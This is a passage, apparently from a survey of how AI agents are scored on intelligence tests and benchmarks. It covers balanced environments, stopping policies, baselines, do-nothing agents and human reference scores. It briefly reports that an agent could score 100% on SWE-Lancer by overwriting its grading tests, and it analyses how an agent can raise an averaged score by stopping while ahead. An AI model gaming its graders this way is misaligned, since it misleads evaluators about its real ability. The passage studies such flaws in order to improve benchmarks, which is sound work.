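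On such a machine, Υ(π̄) = −Υ(π) for every agent. An agent that ignores its rewards is its own dual, because reversing the rewards doesn't change its actions. Its universal intelligence therefore equals its own negative, which means it must be 0. This applies to the random agent and any other agent that ignores its rewards, however skilled. Deep Blue, for example, always plays to win, so it would lose as much reward in a copy of chess that rewards defeat as it gains in ordinary chess.

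*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) considers it reasonable to require that all such agents score 0. It also proves that a symmetry condition which looks weaker already implies that an agent and its dual have opposite scores. The proof uses an agent that is half π and half π̄. This mixture must score 0, and its score is the average of the scores of π and π̄, so the two scores must be opposite. The choice of zero is a convention. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) uses rewards between 0 and 1, where a symmetric weighting gives random play a score of 1/2.

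Alexander and Hutter's result means that a test with negated copies can't separate any two agents that ignore their rewards. For example, a robot built to follow the white ball scores 1 in the game with two balls and −1 in its copy, so over both it ties with a robot that presses at random. This seems at first to conflict with the requirement that environments be discriminative.

A balanced set of environments can still distinguish agents that learn from agents that don't. Suppose an environment has two buttons, and each button either always earns 1 or always earns −1, so there are four possible environments. The table shows the long-run average reward of three agents in each. The learner tries button 1 first, switches to button 2 if button 1 earns −1, and stays with any button that earns 1.

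| Button 1 earns | Button 2 earns | Random agent | Always button 1 | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The first and last environments are negated copies of each other, as are the middle two. The agents that ignore their rewards average 0, and the learner averages 1/2. In the first and last environments, the agent's choices don't affect its rewards, so a tester who required reward sensitivity would exclude them. The learner's lead would then double to 1, and each remaining environment would be balanced on its own. In this small example, balance and discriminativeness support each other.

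Whether agents that ignore rewards should all score 0 depends on how they learn their task. In universal intelligence, an agent learns its task only from the reward, so one that ignores the reward can't know whether the white ball is good or bad, and any success is luck. But if the task is a written instruction to fix a software bug, a copy of the environment that kept the instruction and reversed the scoring would penalize every agent that did what it was told. The instruction would have to be reversed too, which would change the task to leaving the bug in place.

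### When every agent ties

A set of environments can be so symmetric that all agents get exactly the same expected score. Hibbard (2008) describes such a set in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*. The environments are finite state machines, and all machines with the same number of states have the same weight. The set includes every machine that never returns to an earlier state during the test.

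The proof compares pairs of machines. For any state and any action available there, each machine that gives a reward of 1 has a counterpart in the set that gives −1 and is otherwise identical. The agent has never been in this state before, so it can't tell the two machines apart and behaves the same way in both until it gets the reward. The same is true of any other two possible rewards. All rewards are therefore equally likely at every step, whatever the agent does, and its expected score is their average. If the possible rewards are −1, 0 and 1, every agent has an expected score of 0.

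This set is balanced in the strictest sense, but it is useless for ranking agents. Within a single environment, some sequences of actions may score far higher than others. But for each environment in which an agent's choices score well, there are others in which the same choices score badly, and the agent cannot work out from its observations which kind it is in.

The result is related to Wolpert and Macready's "no free lunch" theorem, under which all optimization methods perform equally well on average over all finite problems. The result depends on states never repeating. The four two-button environments also include every possible assignment of rewards, with equal weight. But the learner can do better than the others there because it faces the same two buttons repeatedly, so its first reward gives it information about the next. If the buttons' rewards were redrawn at every step, its experience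 would not help it.

Hibbard admits that the condition may seem artificial but argues that the physical universe satisfies it, because the second law of thermodynamics prevents the universe from returning to an earlier state. People can still learn because new situations resemble old ones. In Hibbard's set of machines, this resemblance doesn't help, because for any pattern, the machines that break it count as much as those that continue it.

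Negated copies do not cause this tie. If an environment follows a simple rule, its negated copy follows the same rule with the signs reversed, and an agent can learn either just as easily. The tie arises when the tester also includes every irregular variation and gives it the same weight as the regular environments. Hibbard concludes that a useful measure must give more weight to environments where the past helps predict the future. Weighting by Kolmogorov complexity does this, because short programs produce regular behaviour.

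However, this weighting can make almost the entire ranking depend on a single environment. Hibbard proves that for any environment, there is a reference machine that gives it a weight of 1/2 and gives all the others together as little weight as one likes. To prevent this, he recommends writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations and setting lower and upper limits on program length.

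## Agents that choose when to act or stop

In a balanced environment, a random agent has an expected score of zero, but scores may still be unreliable if the test lasts a fixed time and agents control their own pace. Hernández-Orallo introduces the problem with an example of four students taking a half-hour test. Each student gets a new exercise after finishing the last one, so faster students attempt more.

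| Student | Exercises attempted | Correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 10 | 2/3 |
| Second | 42 | 18 | 3/7 |
| Third | 5 | 4 | 4/5 |
| Fourth | 5,000 | 50 | 1/100 |

The fourth student works very fast and answers at random, yet has the highest total. Ranking the four students by average instead of total exactly reverses their order.

A compromise between the two scores doesn't solve the problem. Hernández-Orallo considers multiplying the average by the square root of the speed. With speed in exercises per hour, the students get 3.65, 3.93, 2.53 and 1.00, so the second student wins. (The paper prints different values, which don't follow from its formula.) But someone who guessed right only once in 1,000 exercises would overtake all four by attempting about 7.7 million. The same can happen with any score that grows without limit as speed increases.

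Averaging over the exercises attempted removes the advantage of speed, as it did for the robots that pressed buttons at different rates. But it also lets an agent raise its average by stopping at the right moment.

### Stopping while ahead

Suppose each play earns +1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. An agent plays as fast as it can and stops once its average is positive.

The agent can first go ahead only after an odd number of plays. Half the time it wins the first play and stops with an average of 1. To first go ahead after three plays, it must lose once and then win twice, which has a probability of 1/8 and gives an average of 1/3. It can first go ahead after five plays in two ways: two losses followed by three wins, or a loss, a win, a loss and two wins.

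| Plays | Sequences | Probability | Average reward | Contribution to expected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 2 | 1/16 | 1/5 | 0.013 |
| 7 | 5 | 5/128 | 1/7 | 0.006 |

These four cases already contribute 0.56. In general, the number of sequences that first put the agent ahead after 2k + 1 plays is the Catalan number Cₖ, which equals (2k choose k)/(k + 1). Each sequence has a probability of 1/2^(2k+1) and contains k + 1 wins. Lu (2016), in *Analysis of the Chow-Robbins Game*, adds up the expected share of wins over all k:

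½ Σ (2k choose k) / (4ᵏ(2k + 1)) = ½ arcsin(1) = π/4

The average reward is 1 less than twice the share of wins, so its expected value is π/2 − 1, or about 0.571. Lu also proves that the agent eventually goes ahead with probability 1.

Hernández-Orallo gives a slightly higher figure, 0.58, which he gets from optimal stopping theory as 0.79 × 2 − 1. In the Chow-Robbins game, a player flips a coin, stops at any time and receives the proportion of heads. The best strategy sometimes keeps flipping when heads are narrowly ahead. Its expected proportion is between 0.79295301 and 0.79295560, equivalent to an average reward of about 0.586, so the 0.58 is a rounded value for this strategy. Stopping as soon as heads are ahead lowers the average reward by only about 0.015.

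The gain comes entirely from averaging. If the test allows 100 plays, about 92% of these agents get ahead and finish with a total of 1. The other 8% finish with an average total of about −11.6, so the expected total is still 0. But the average per play divides the small wins by the number of plays taken, often only one, three or five, and the large losses by 100, so the expected average is 0.56. Testing the agent in more environments doesn't help, because it can use the same strategy in each one.

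### An average with diminishing history

To control the agent's pace, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe consider a time limit for each action and a fixed time slot for each interaction. But no fixed duration suits every agent, and time slots make fast agents wait. Giving slow actions more weight would encourage an agent to delay an action it was sure was good, while giving quick actions more weight would again favour fast, mediocre agents.

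They propose to leave the pace to the agent but count fewer of its rewards if it stops. If an agent has completed n interactions, its last action came at time t, and the test has lasted for time τ, the score is the average of its first n* rewards, where

n* = ⌊n·t/τ⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. An agent that acts once a second throughout a 600-second test has t = τ, so all its rewards count. If it made 100 plays in the first minute and then stopped, only the first ten would count.

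The rule discards the latest rewards first, including the wins that made the agent stop. Suppose an agent plays once a second, loses, wins twice and stops. If the test ends at that moment, the agent scores 1/3. If the test ends a second later, only the loss and the first win count, and the agent scores 0. If it ends between the fifth second and the ninth, only the loss counts, and the agent scores −1. If it ends after that, no rewards count, and the agent scores 0.

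Hernández-Orallo proves that, in a balanced environment, a policy that always eventually stops cannot keep a positive expected score as τ goes to infinity. This result concerns the limit, so an agent that has only just stopped may still benefit. It also assumes that the agent doesn't know τ. An agent that knew the test would last 600 seconds could do nothing until the last half-second, then play at random 1,000 times a second and stop once it was two wins ahead. The rule would then discard only its last reward, leaving it one win ahead, and its expected score would be about 1/3.

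Another theorem in the paper states that a random agent acting at a constant rate has a limiting score of 0 in every balanced environment, under any stopping policy. This is true of the game with independent wins and losses, but not of the two unmarked doors, one leading to +1 forever and the other to −1. An agent can choose a door at random, keep playing if the first reward is +1, and stop if it is −1. Its score tends to 1 behind the good door and to 0 behind the bad one, so its expected score tends to 1/2. Requiring reward sensitivity doesn't fix this, because the same policy has a limiting expected score of 3/8 with the altered doors, where every press affects the reward.

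Agents can also pause instead of stopping permanently. The paper shows that an agent benefits from waiting as long as its current score is higher than the score it can expect after its next action. No timing policy is best in every balanced environment, but a policy may still help in some. Hernández-Orallo concludes that a tester has to accept timing as part of the agent's behaviour.

### Twelve features of a scoring rule

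Hernández-Orallo compares the scoring rules on twelve desirable features. In balanced environments, the four rules below share four of them: random agents get a central score, this score doesn't depend on their speed or the length of the test, faster agents beat slower ones of equal performance, and the unit of time doesn't matter. The table shows how he rates the rules on the other eight. Discounted reward is a weighted average that usually gives earlier rewards more weight.

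| Feature | Total | Average | Discounted | Average with diminishing history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, mediocre agents can't score well | no | yes | no | yes |
| Works at extremely high speeds | no | yes | no | yes |
| Better but slower agents beat worse but faster ones | no | yes | depends on the weights | yes |
| First interactions count no more than later ones | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Score stays within fixed limits | no | yes | yes | yes |
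| Works when decisions take longer and longer | no | yes | no | yes |
| Resists stopping policies | no | no | no | yes |
| Resists other timing policies | no | no | no | no |

The new average has eleven of the twelve features, and the ordinary average has ten. Given the two doors, the assessment of stopping policies is too generous. The rule also works poorly when decisions take longer and longer. If each action comes at more than twice the time of the previous one, then just before each new action the rule leaves out more than half of the agent's rewards.

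No rule in the comparison has all twelve features. If rewards are never negative, total reward resists every kind of timing, because another action can't lower the total. But a random agent can then raise its score by acting faster. Balance corrects this by making losses possible, but this also gives agents a reason to stop. With the two doors, an agent that stops after a first reward of −1 has a positive expected total.

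### When current agents stop

Most benchmarks for language-model agents score finished work instead of averaging a reward for each action, so an agent can't keep a lucky average by stopping and is more likely to lose points by stopping too soon. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 665 runs of seven models on AutoLab, a set of 36 research-engineering tasks with limits of 2 to 12 hours. AutoLab keeps the best submission, so further work can't lower the score. Even so, 66% of the runs ended because the agent stopped, typically after about a third of the time allowed. Similar runs of the same model on the same task that continued past that point gained another 4.8 points out of 100 by the deadline.

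The choice between totals and averages also affects the ranking here. The two models that stopped earliest ranked last by improvement per hour allowed, but first and second by improvement per hour worked. A user who has set aside the whole time would care about the first ranking, while one who pays by the hour might prefer the second.

Agents may also stop too late. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) found that frontier models were too optimistic about their remaining budgets and kept using them on tasks they were unlikely to complete.

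A time limit can change an agent's behaviour even if the agent never reaches it. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 26 engineering tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher on an aircraft design task when told it had eight hours instead of four, although no run reached its limit and most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours.

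The time limit also affected the ranking. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time. The two were level at a quarter, and Claude Fable 5.2 led by 10 points at the full limit. GPT-6 Astra used nearly all the time at every limit, while Claude Fable 5.2 stopped after 82% to 88% of it.

Hernández-Orallo's stopping theorem requires that agents not know the length of the test. The evaluation group METR (2026) argues that agents should ideally know their budget and the scoring rule, because people plan differently for a day of work than for a week. METR's advice seems right for benchmarks like OWE-Bench, where the score depends on hidden cases and the agent can't see when it is ahead. In a test that shows the agent every reward, the same information would help it decide when to stop.

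### Scores at several budgets

Because rankings can change with the budget, a score at a single budget may mislead. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute estimates the longest cybersecurity tasks, measured by the time a human expert needs, that the best models have at least an 80% chance of completing. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. The institute recommends reporting a curve of scores against budgets.

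Evaluators can draw part of such a curve from recorded runs, without running the agents again. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) replayed about 6,000 runs of coding agents and applied hidden tests to the code after each change, which showed what each agent would have submitted if stopped at that point. One rule stopped an agent when its own tests had passed twice on the same code. In a new set of runs, this rule cut the cost by 23% and lowered the success rate by 1.0 percentage point, though the data couldn't rule out a loss of more than 2 points.

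A replay shows the effect of an unexpected interruption, which is also how the 2010 anytime test ends. It doesn't show how the agent would have worked if it had known about the shorter limit. OWE-Bench results suggest that knowing the limit can make a large difference for some models.

### Late answers

A test with a deadline needs a rule for scoring late answers. *TML-Bench* (2026) tests data-science agents with limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds, and counts a run that goes over the limit as a timeout even if the agent has already produced a submission. An agent that tries to improve a usable answer near the deadline therefore risks a timeout, whereas on AutoLab its best submission would still count.

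Reporting speed and quality separately can hide how much value is lost when answers are late. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, simulated laboratory decisions in which the system rejects a sample if the model's answer is late. In their example, half the answers arrive on time and the average answer is worth 0.2 more than rejection. Multiplying the two gives an apparent gain of 0.1 per decision, but the actual gain is only 0.025 if the on-time answers are worth 0.05 more than rejection and the late ones 0.35 more.

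In a test of Claude Haiku 5.5 with a 2.1-second deadline, late answers were worth about five times as much as on-time ones when the model reasoned before answering. Multiplying the averages predicted about twice the value that the model delivered. Scoring the action that the system carries out solves this problem.

### Repeated attempts

An agent can also use a fixed budget for several attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) allowed up to 999 submissions per run and counted a question as solved if any of them was correct. In one condition, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. This is close to the policy of stopping while ahead. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, repeated submissions added 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and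 9.3 without it.

Part of such a gain may come from guessing. An agent with a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

More attempts can also leave too little time for each one. Cole and colleagues compared one full-length run with two half-length runs, keeping whichever short run did better on the test cases available to the agent. The full-length run scored 5.7 points higher on average over five tasks. It would still have scored 3.4 points higher if they had chosen the short run by its hidden score.

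METR describes a measure called cost-of-pass that accounts for repeated attempts by dividing the cost of one attempt by its probability of success. If the measure uses time, the fourth student in Hernández-Orallo's example is the best, with one correct answer every 36 seconds, and the third is the worst, with one every seven and a half minutes. That ranking is reasonable if wrong answers do no harm and checking takes no effort, as when a program can test whether a password works. If a person has to check each answer, they must reject 4,950 wrong answers to find the fourth student's 50 correct ones.

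## Reference scores in current agent benchmarks

A score of zero has a fixed meaning in a balanced environment, because random play averages zero there. Most current agent benchmarks start from a raw score instead, such as the share of tasks that an agent completed. A raw score of 40% could be excellent on one benchmark and worse than doing nothing on another. To make such scores easier to interpret, testers often rescale them with two reference scores:

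normalized score = (agent − baseline) / (reference − baseline)

This formula sets both the zero and the unit of the scale, while balancing expected scores sets only the zero. The baseline, usually a weak agent's score, becomes 0. The reference, which is either a stronger agent's score or the highest possible score, becomes 1. An agent halfway between them gets 0.5, one below the baseline gets a negative score, and one above the reference gets more than 1.

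### Correction for guessing

On a test with four options per question, an agent that picks at random gets 25% right on average. With 25% as the baseline and 100% as the reference, an agent that gets 40% right has a normalized score of (40 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 20%. This corrects for guessing, because an agent that knew 20% of the answers and guessed the rest would get 20% plus a quarter of the remaining 80%, or 40%.

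The interpretation fails if the agent can rule out some options. An agent that always eliminated two of the four but had to guess between the other two would get 50% right on average. Its corrected score would be 33%, although it never knew an answer.

According to *Included benchmarks*, the research group Epoch AI makes this correction before combining benchmarks into an index, wherever random guessing would score above 0. It also lowers the highest possible score if a benchmark has a known error rate. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in Tiers 1 to 3, so Epoch AI treats 57% as the maximum, which turns a raw score of 30% into 53%.

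The same formula can measure how well an automatic grader agrees with a benchmark's official verdicts. Some agreement occurs by chance, so *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses Cohen's κ (kappa), which takes chance agreement as the baseline and perfect agreement as the reference. If 70% of attempts fail, a grader that rejects everything agrees with the official verdict 70% of the time, but its κ is 0.

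Most agent tasks don't offer a list of options, so guessing scores close to 0. Random keystrokes, for example, will hardly ever fix a software bug. An agent may still be able to earn points without any ability, and the simplest way to try is to do nothing.

### An agent that does nothing

In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and can change records in the company's database. The benchmark grades each task by comparing the final database with the correct one. For some tasks, it also checks whether the agent's replies contain certain text.

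Some customers ask for things that the company's rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that never looks anything up also leaves it unchanged.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that did nothing. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o had passed about 35% of the airline tasks. Another trivial agent, which put the whole database into its reply, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because the grader only checked whether the reply contained the right text.

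Repeating the test doesn't expose the do-nothing agent. τ-bench also reports how often an agent passes the same task in all k attempts. An agent whose results vary scores lower as k grows, but the do-nothing agent scores 38% for any k.

Using 38% as the baseline in the formula would not solve the problem. Correction for guessing works because an agent can guess whenever it doesn't know the answer, so guessing adds to the score it earns from what it knows. But an agent that tries to help every customer no longer automatically passes the tasks it would have passed by doing nothing.

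The do-nothing agent passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks, or 38%. Suppose another agent completes 16 of the other 31 tasks but wrongly grants all 19 requests that it should refuse. It passes 32% of the tasks, so its normalized score is (32 − 38)/(100 − 38), or about −10%, even though it can do about half the tasks that require action. Separate scores for action tasks and refusal tasks are more informative. This agent gets 52% and 0%, and the do-nothing agent gets 0% and 100%.

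Researchers have since corrected τ-bench several times, mainly for other faults. *SABER* (2025) introduced τ-Bench Verified, which fixes annotation errors and clarifies contradictory policies. A Princeton University page, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists known issues in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes a version that keeps the other 26. The listed faults include wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, but not tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, counts 29 airline tasks that changed in τ³-bench, the third version. The changes affect customers' instructions and answer keys but not the company's policies.

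In τ²-bench, the second version of τ-bench, an agent can still pass some tasks by doing nothing. Zhang and colleagues found 23 such tasks in the airline set, which is 46% if the set still has 50. Cao's results on the airline tasks work out to 60% for GPT-5, 47.5% for Kimi-K2-Thinking and 40% for Mistral-Large-3. If the two studies used the same version of the tasks, a do-nothing agent would score slightly below Kimi-K2-Thinking and above Mistral-Large-3.

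### Benchmarks without a baseline

Running a do-nothing agent before publication would have revealed the tasks that an agent can pass without doing anything. Zhu and colleagues applied a checklist to ten widely used agent benchmarks, and nine of them reported no result for a trivial agent. The exception, GAIA, reported results for a search engine. Four of the ten, including τ-bench and SWE-bench Verified, also had no human or other non-AI baseline. Zhu and colleagues found that a do-nothing agent could pass 4.4% of the tasks in WebArena, which tests agents on copies of real websites.

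Some newer benchmarks check whether an agent can pass tasks without attempting them. *MultiVerse* (2026), which tests agents on tasks that span several online services, reports that an agent that gives one fixed reply and uses no tools passes none of its 397 validation tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that doing nothing failed all 72 tasks they kept from Terminal-Bench 4.0 and TB-Science, two benchmarks in which agents work in a computer terminal.

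A raw score of 0 can mean "no ability" only if an agent that does nothing scores 0. Even then, agents can get points for tasks they haven't done correctly. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without solving any task, by overwriting the tests that grade its work. Zhang and colleagues found 33 tasks in τ²-bench where doing nothing fails but the grader accepts some slightly wrong attempts. On these tasks, the grader rejected only 53% of the attempts that skipped a required step or got one detail wrong.

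### When human and random play are close

In video games, testers often use random play as the baseline and a human's score as the reference. Suppose two agents play two games:

| | Random play | Human | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 300 |
| Game 2 | 0 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

Agent A's normalized score is (400 − 100)/(200 − 100), or 300%, in game 1 and 40% in game 2, for a mean of 170%. A falls well short of the human in game 2, but the mean makes it look far better than a human. Human and random play are only 100 points apart in game 1, so one extra point there raises the mean as much as 100 extra points in game 2.

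Agent B scores 200% and 100%, so it is at least as good as the human in both games. But its mean is 150%, which ranks it below A.

Subtracting random play's score doesn't change the order of agents that play the same games, but dividing by the gap between the human and random scores can, because games with smaller gaps count more. Suppose a second measurement put random play's score in game 1 at 0 instead of 100. A would then score 200% in that game and B 150%, and their mean scores would be 120% and 125%. B would lead, even though the agents' and the human's raw scores hadn't changed.

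A small gap also magnifies the effect of errors in the reference scores. If random play in game 1 really averages 150, A's score there should be 500%, not 300%.

One remedy is to cap each game's score at 100%, which gives A a mean of 70% and B a mean of 100%. But it also hides real differences, since the agents now tie in game 1. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests how well agents tune the settings of machine-learning programs, limits each task's score to between −1 and 1 because a small gap would otherwise give a task too much influence. It also reports the share of tasks on which the agent improves on the baseline, which doesn't depend on the size of the gap but counts tiny and large improvements equally. A third remedy is to use the median, which one extreme game can't move far if there are many games.

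Random play is an easy baseline to measure, because a short program can produce as many runs as the tester wants. It is also well defined once the tester has fixed the list of available actions. But it is not very informative for games in which it always fails. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, is designed to avoid levels that random play can win. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets the threshold at one success in 10,000 attempts, but allows for some luck in the easy opening levels. Subtracting a baseline so close to 0 changes almost nothing, so the scale depends almost entirely on the other reference score. An agent that has worked out half the rules of a game may also score 0, the same as one that has learned nothing.

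### Starting solutions and reference solutions

For research and engineering tasks, where random actions are hopeless, a tester can supply a solution for the agent to improve. An early example is RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks that METR introduced in 2024. It gives the agent a starting solution and scales scores so that this solution gets 0 and a reference solution gets 1. A score of 0 is therefore the baseline for doing nothing, and a negative score means the agent made the solution worse.

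The scale also has room above 1 for agents that beat the reference solution, while a pass-or-fail score does not. AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* shows later results in pass-or-fail form, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.97 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.62. This leaves hardly any room for a stronger model to score higher than Claude Opus 4.6.

Recent benchmarks use similar scales with different reference points. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), agents try to invent better machine-learning methods. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) presents environments that test whether AI can make discoveries. Developers also rescale scores to track their own models, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes.

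| Scale | A score of 0 means | A score of 1 means |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | as good as the starting solution | as good as the reference solution |
| *AgentHPOBench* | as good as the result before the agent's first change | at least as good as a reference result from the task's code repository |
| *Apodex Discovery* | as good as a random guess or a default recipe | as good as the best result known to be attainable |
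| *MLS-Bench* | as good as the worst supplied method | the top of the scale, well above the best supplied method, which scores 0.5 |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | as good as a model that the developers want to match or beat | as good as a stronger model that is their current target |

Scores on *Apodex Discovery* and *MLS-Bench* aren't interchangeable, even though both scales run from 0 to 1. An agent that equals the best established method could score 1 on *Apodex Discovery* but only 0.5 on *MLS-Bench*.

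Scores on this kind of scale depend heavily on how good the starting solution is. If the reference solution is 90% accurate and the agent's is 70% accurate, the agent scores 0.5 when the starting solution was 50% accurate but only 0.2 when it was 65% accurate. Closing the gap between the starting and reference solutions may also take an afternoon in one task and months of research in another, yet an average over tasks treats both gaps as equal.

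References can also go out of date. The developers of the Beam model replaced their upper reference with stronger models as their work progressed. If the lower reference is 50 and the upper one rises from 70 to 80, the normalized score of a model with a raw score of 60 drops from 0.5 to 0.33, even though the model hasn't gotten worse. As the report says, combined scores are directly comparable only if they use the same references. *Apodex Discovery* avoids these shifts by fixing both references when it builds a task, but the "best known" result may later be surpassed.

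### Human action counts in ARC-AGI-3

A human reference score makes an agent's result easy to interpret, but the interpretation depends on who took the test and under what conditions. ARC-AGI-3 is a useful example because its designers describe both in detail.

An agent in ARC-AGI-3 sees a grid of coloured cells and must discover the rules and the goal of each game by acting. For every level it completes, the benchmark compares the number of actions it took, a, with a human baseline, h. The score for the level is

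(h/a)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25% on a level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. A level the agent doesn't complete scores 0. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level makes up 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A total of 0 means the agent completed no levels, and 100% means it completed them all about as efficiently as the human baseline.

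The square reduces the reward for trying actions blindly until something works. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the square also penalizes exploration, which an agent needs in a game without instructions. But human players had to explore too, and the baseline includes their exploratory actions.

The designers cap the score so that a shortcut through one level can't dominate the result. Their text gives the cap as 115% per level, but their formula caps h/a at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132%. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, applies the 1.15 cap after squaring. A game's total also can't exceed the weighted share of levels the agent completed.

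When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the four frontier models on its official leaderboard scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. The test stops an agent after about five times the human number of actions, so the lowest score for a completed level is about 4%. An agent that completes only the first level of a five-level game, and barely does so, scores about 0.27% for the game. The models may therefore have completed some easy opening levels inefficiently and almost nothing after that. Differences of a few tenths of a percentage point are weak evidence about which model was better.

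### Who the humans were

Ten members of the public tried each game, without instructions, at a testing centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they completed. The designers excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort.

The designers set each level's baseline at the upper median of the action counts of players who completed it. If four or five people completed the level, the baseline is the third-lowest count. People who gave up don't affect the baseline, so it describes a typical successful player, and a typical tester might score well below 100%.

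The paper reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. A game qualified if at least two of its ten testers completed it, though six or more completed many of the games. Every game is therefore solvable, but any one person may not be able to solve them all. The designers also revised games that people found too hard, so humans' success on the final set is partly a result of the designers' selection.

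The choice of reference player greatly affects the score because the ratio of the player's actions to the agent's is squared. Suppose five people complete a level in 40, 50, 60, 80 and 120 actions, and an agent takes 120. ARC-AGI-3 compares the agent with the third-fastest player, so the agent scores 25%. It would score 11% if compared with the fastest player and 100% if compared with the slowest.

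The human players' pay depended on finishing games rather than on using few actions, so players with a different incentive might have set a stricter baseline. The prompt for AI models likewise gives winning as the goal and doesn't mention efficiency. The score doesn't count time spent thinking, but the testers asked people to stop after about 20 minutes per game.

Other benchmarks use different measures of human performance. AI GameStore, which *VISTA* also uses, sets the median human score to 100. It divides by this median without first subtracting random play's score, so random play in game 1 above would get 50. *ALE-Bench* (2025) places an agent on the leaderboard of past programming contests and gives it the performance rating for its rank. Ranks avoid the problem of small gaps, because a narrow win and an easy one move the agent up by the same number of places. But contest entrants are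 usually practised programmers, so beating half of them is much harder than beating half the public.

Human baselines are also expensive. ARC-AGI-3 tested 486 people, whose participation fees alone must have come to at least $56,000. *MultiVerse* has no plans to measure human performance because of the cost of having people carry out hundreds of tasks by hand.

### One scale fitted across benchmarks

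When each benchmark is normalized separately, agents tested on different benchmarks can't be compared directly. An alternative is to estimate the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models jointly, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes as "stitching" benchmarks together. Because individual benchmarks saturate quickly, a combined scale can also track progress for longer than any one of them.

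The Epoch Capabilities Index applies item response theory to whole benchmarks, treating each one as a single task. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability (the ability parameter in item response theory), and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope (the discrimination parameter). The formula then gives a model's expected score on the benchmark instead of its chance of passing a single task.

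The index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, and the calculation finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit all their results together.

In Epoch AI's example, two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI (an earlier relative of ARC-AGI-3), both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an index of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. If one model scores 59% on WeirdML and another scores 72% on ARC-AGI, the results suggest that the two models are equally capable, although their raw scores are 13 points apart. In practice, Epoch AI requires more evidence, including at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model.

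The fit determines only how far apart the models are, so Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Different values for these two models would change the scores but not the order, as long as GPT-5's value stayed higher. This is an advantage over averaging normalized scores, where changing the reference score for a single game can reverse a ranking.

Epoch AI's index has no meaningful zero. A value of 0 doesn't correspond to random play, and a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130. An agent that scored 0 on every benchmark would have no definite place on the scale, because any sufficiently low capability would fit its results. Epoch AI acknowledges that an index value is abstract on its own and provides curves that convert it into expected scores on particular benchmarks.

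The index also doesn't remove the need for a baseline on each benchmark. Its formula assumes that a very weak model scores close to 0, so Epoch AI first corrects scores for guessing. A benchmark on which a do-nothing agent scores 38% would violate the same assumption. τ-bench isn't among the index's 59 benchmarks, but any benchmark whose makers never tested a do-nothing agent could have the same problem.

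A single number can hide large differences between models. One that is strong at coding but weak at interpreting images may have the same index as one with the opposite profile. Epoch AI also uses each model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort, so a user who runs a model with one fixed setting may get a weaker agent than the index indicates.

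## Ranking agents from a small sample of environments

Reference scores make results from different environments easier to compare, but the tester still has to decide how many environments to use. That number depends on how closely matched the agents are and on what share of the environments can separate them.

### What useless environments cost

Suppose agents A and B play the same N environments, and A scores δ (delta) higher on average. A's lead varies between environments with a standard deviation of σ (sigma), so its average over the sample has a standard error of σ/√N. If the true lead is twice the standard error, A comes out ahead about 98% of the time. This requires

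N = (2σ/δ)²

For a lead of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, N is 100. Half the lead would require four times as many environments.

Now suppose that A and B always tie in 80% of the environments. These environments add nothing to A's total lead or to its variation. The tester still needs 100 environments that can separate the agents, and has to run 500 to get them.

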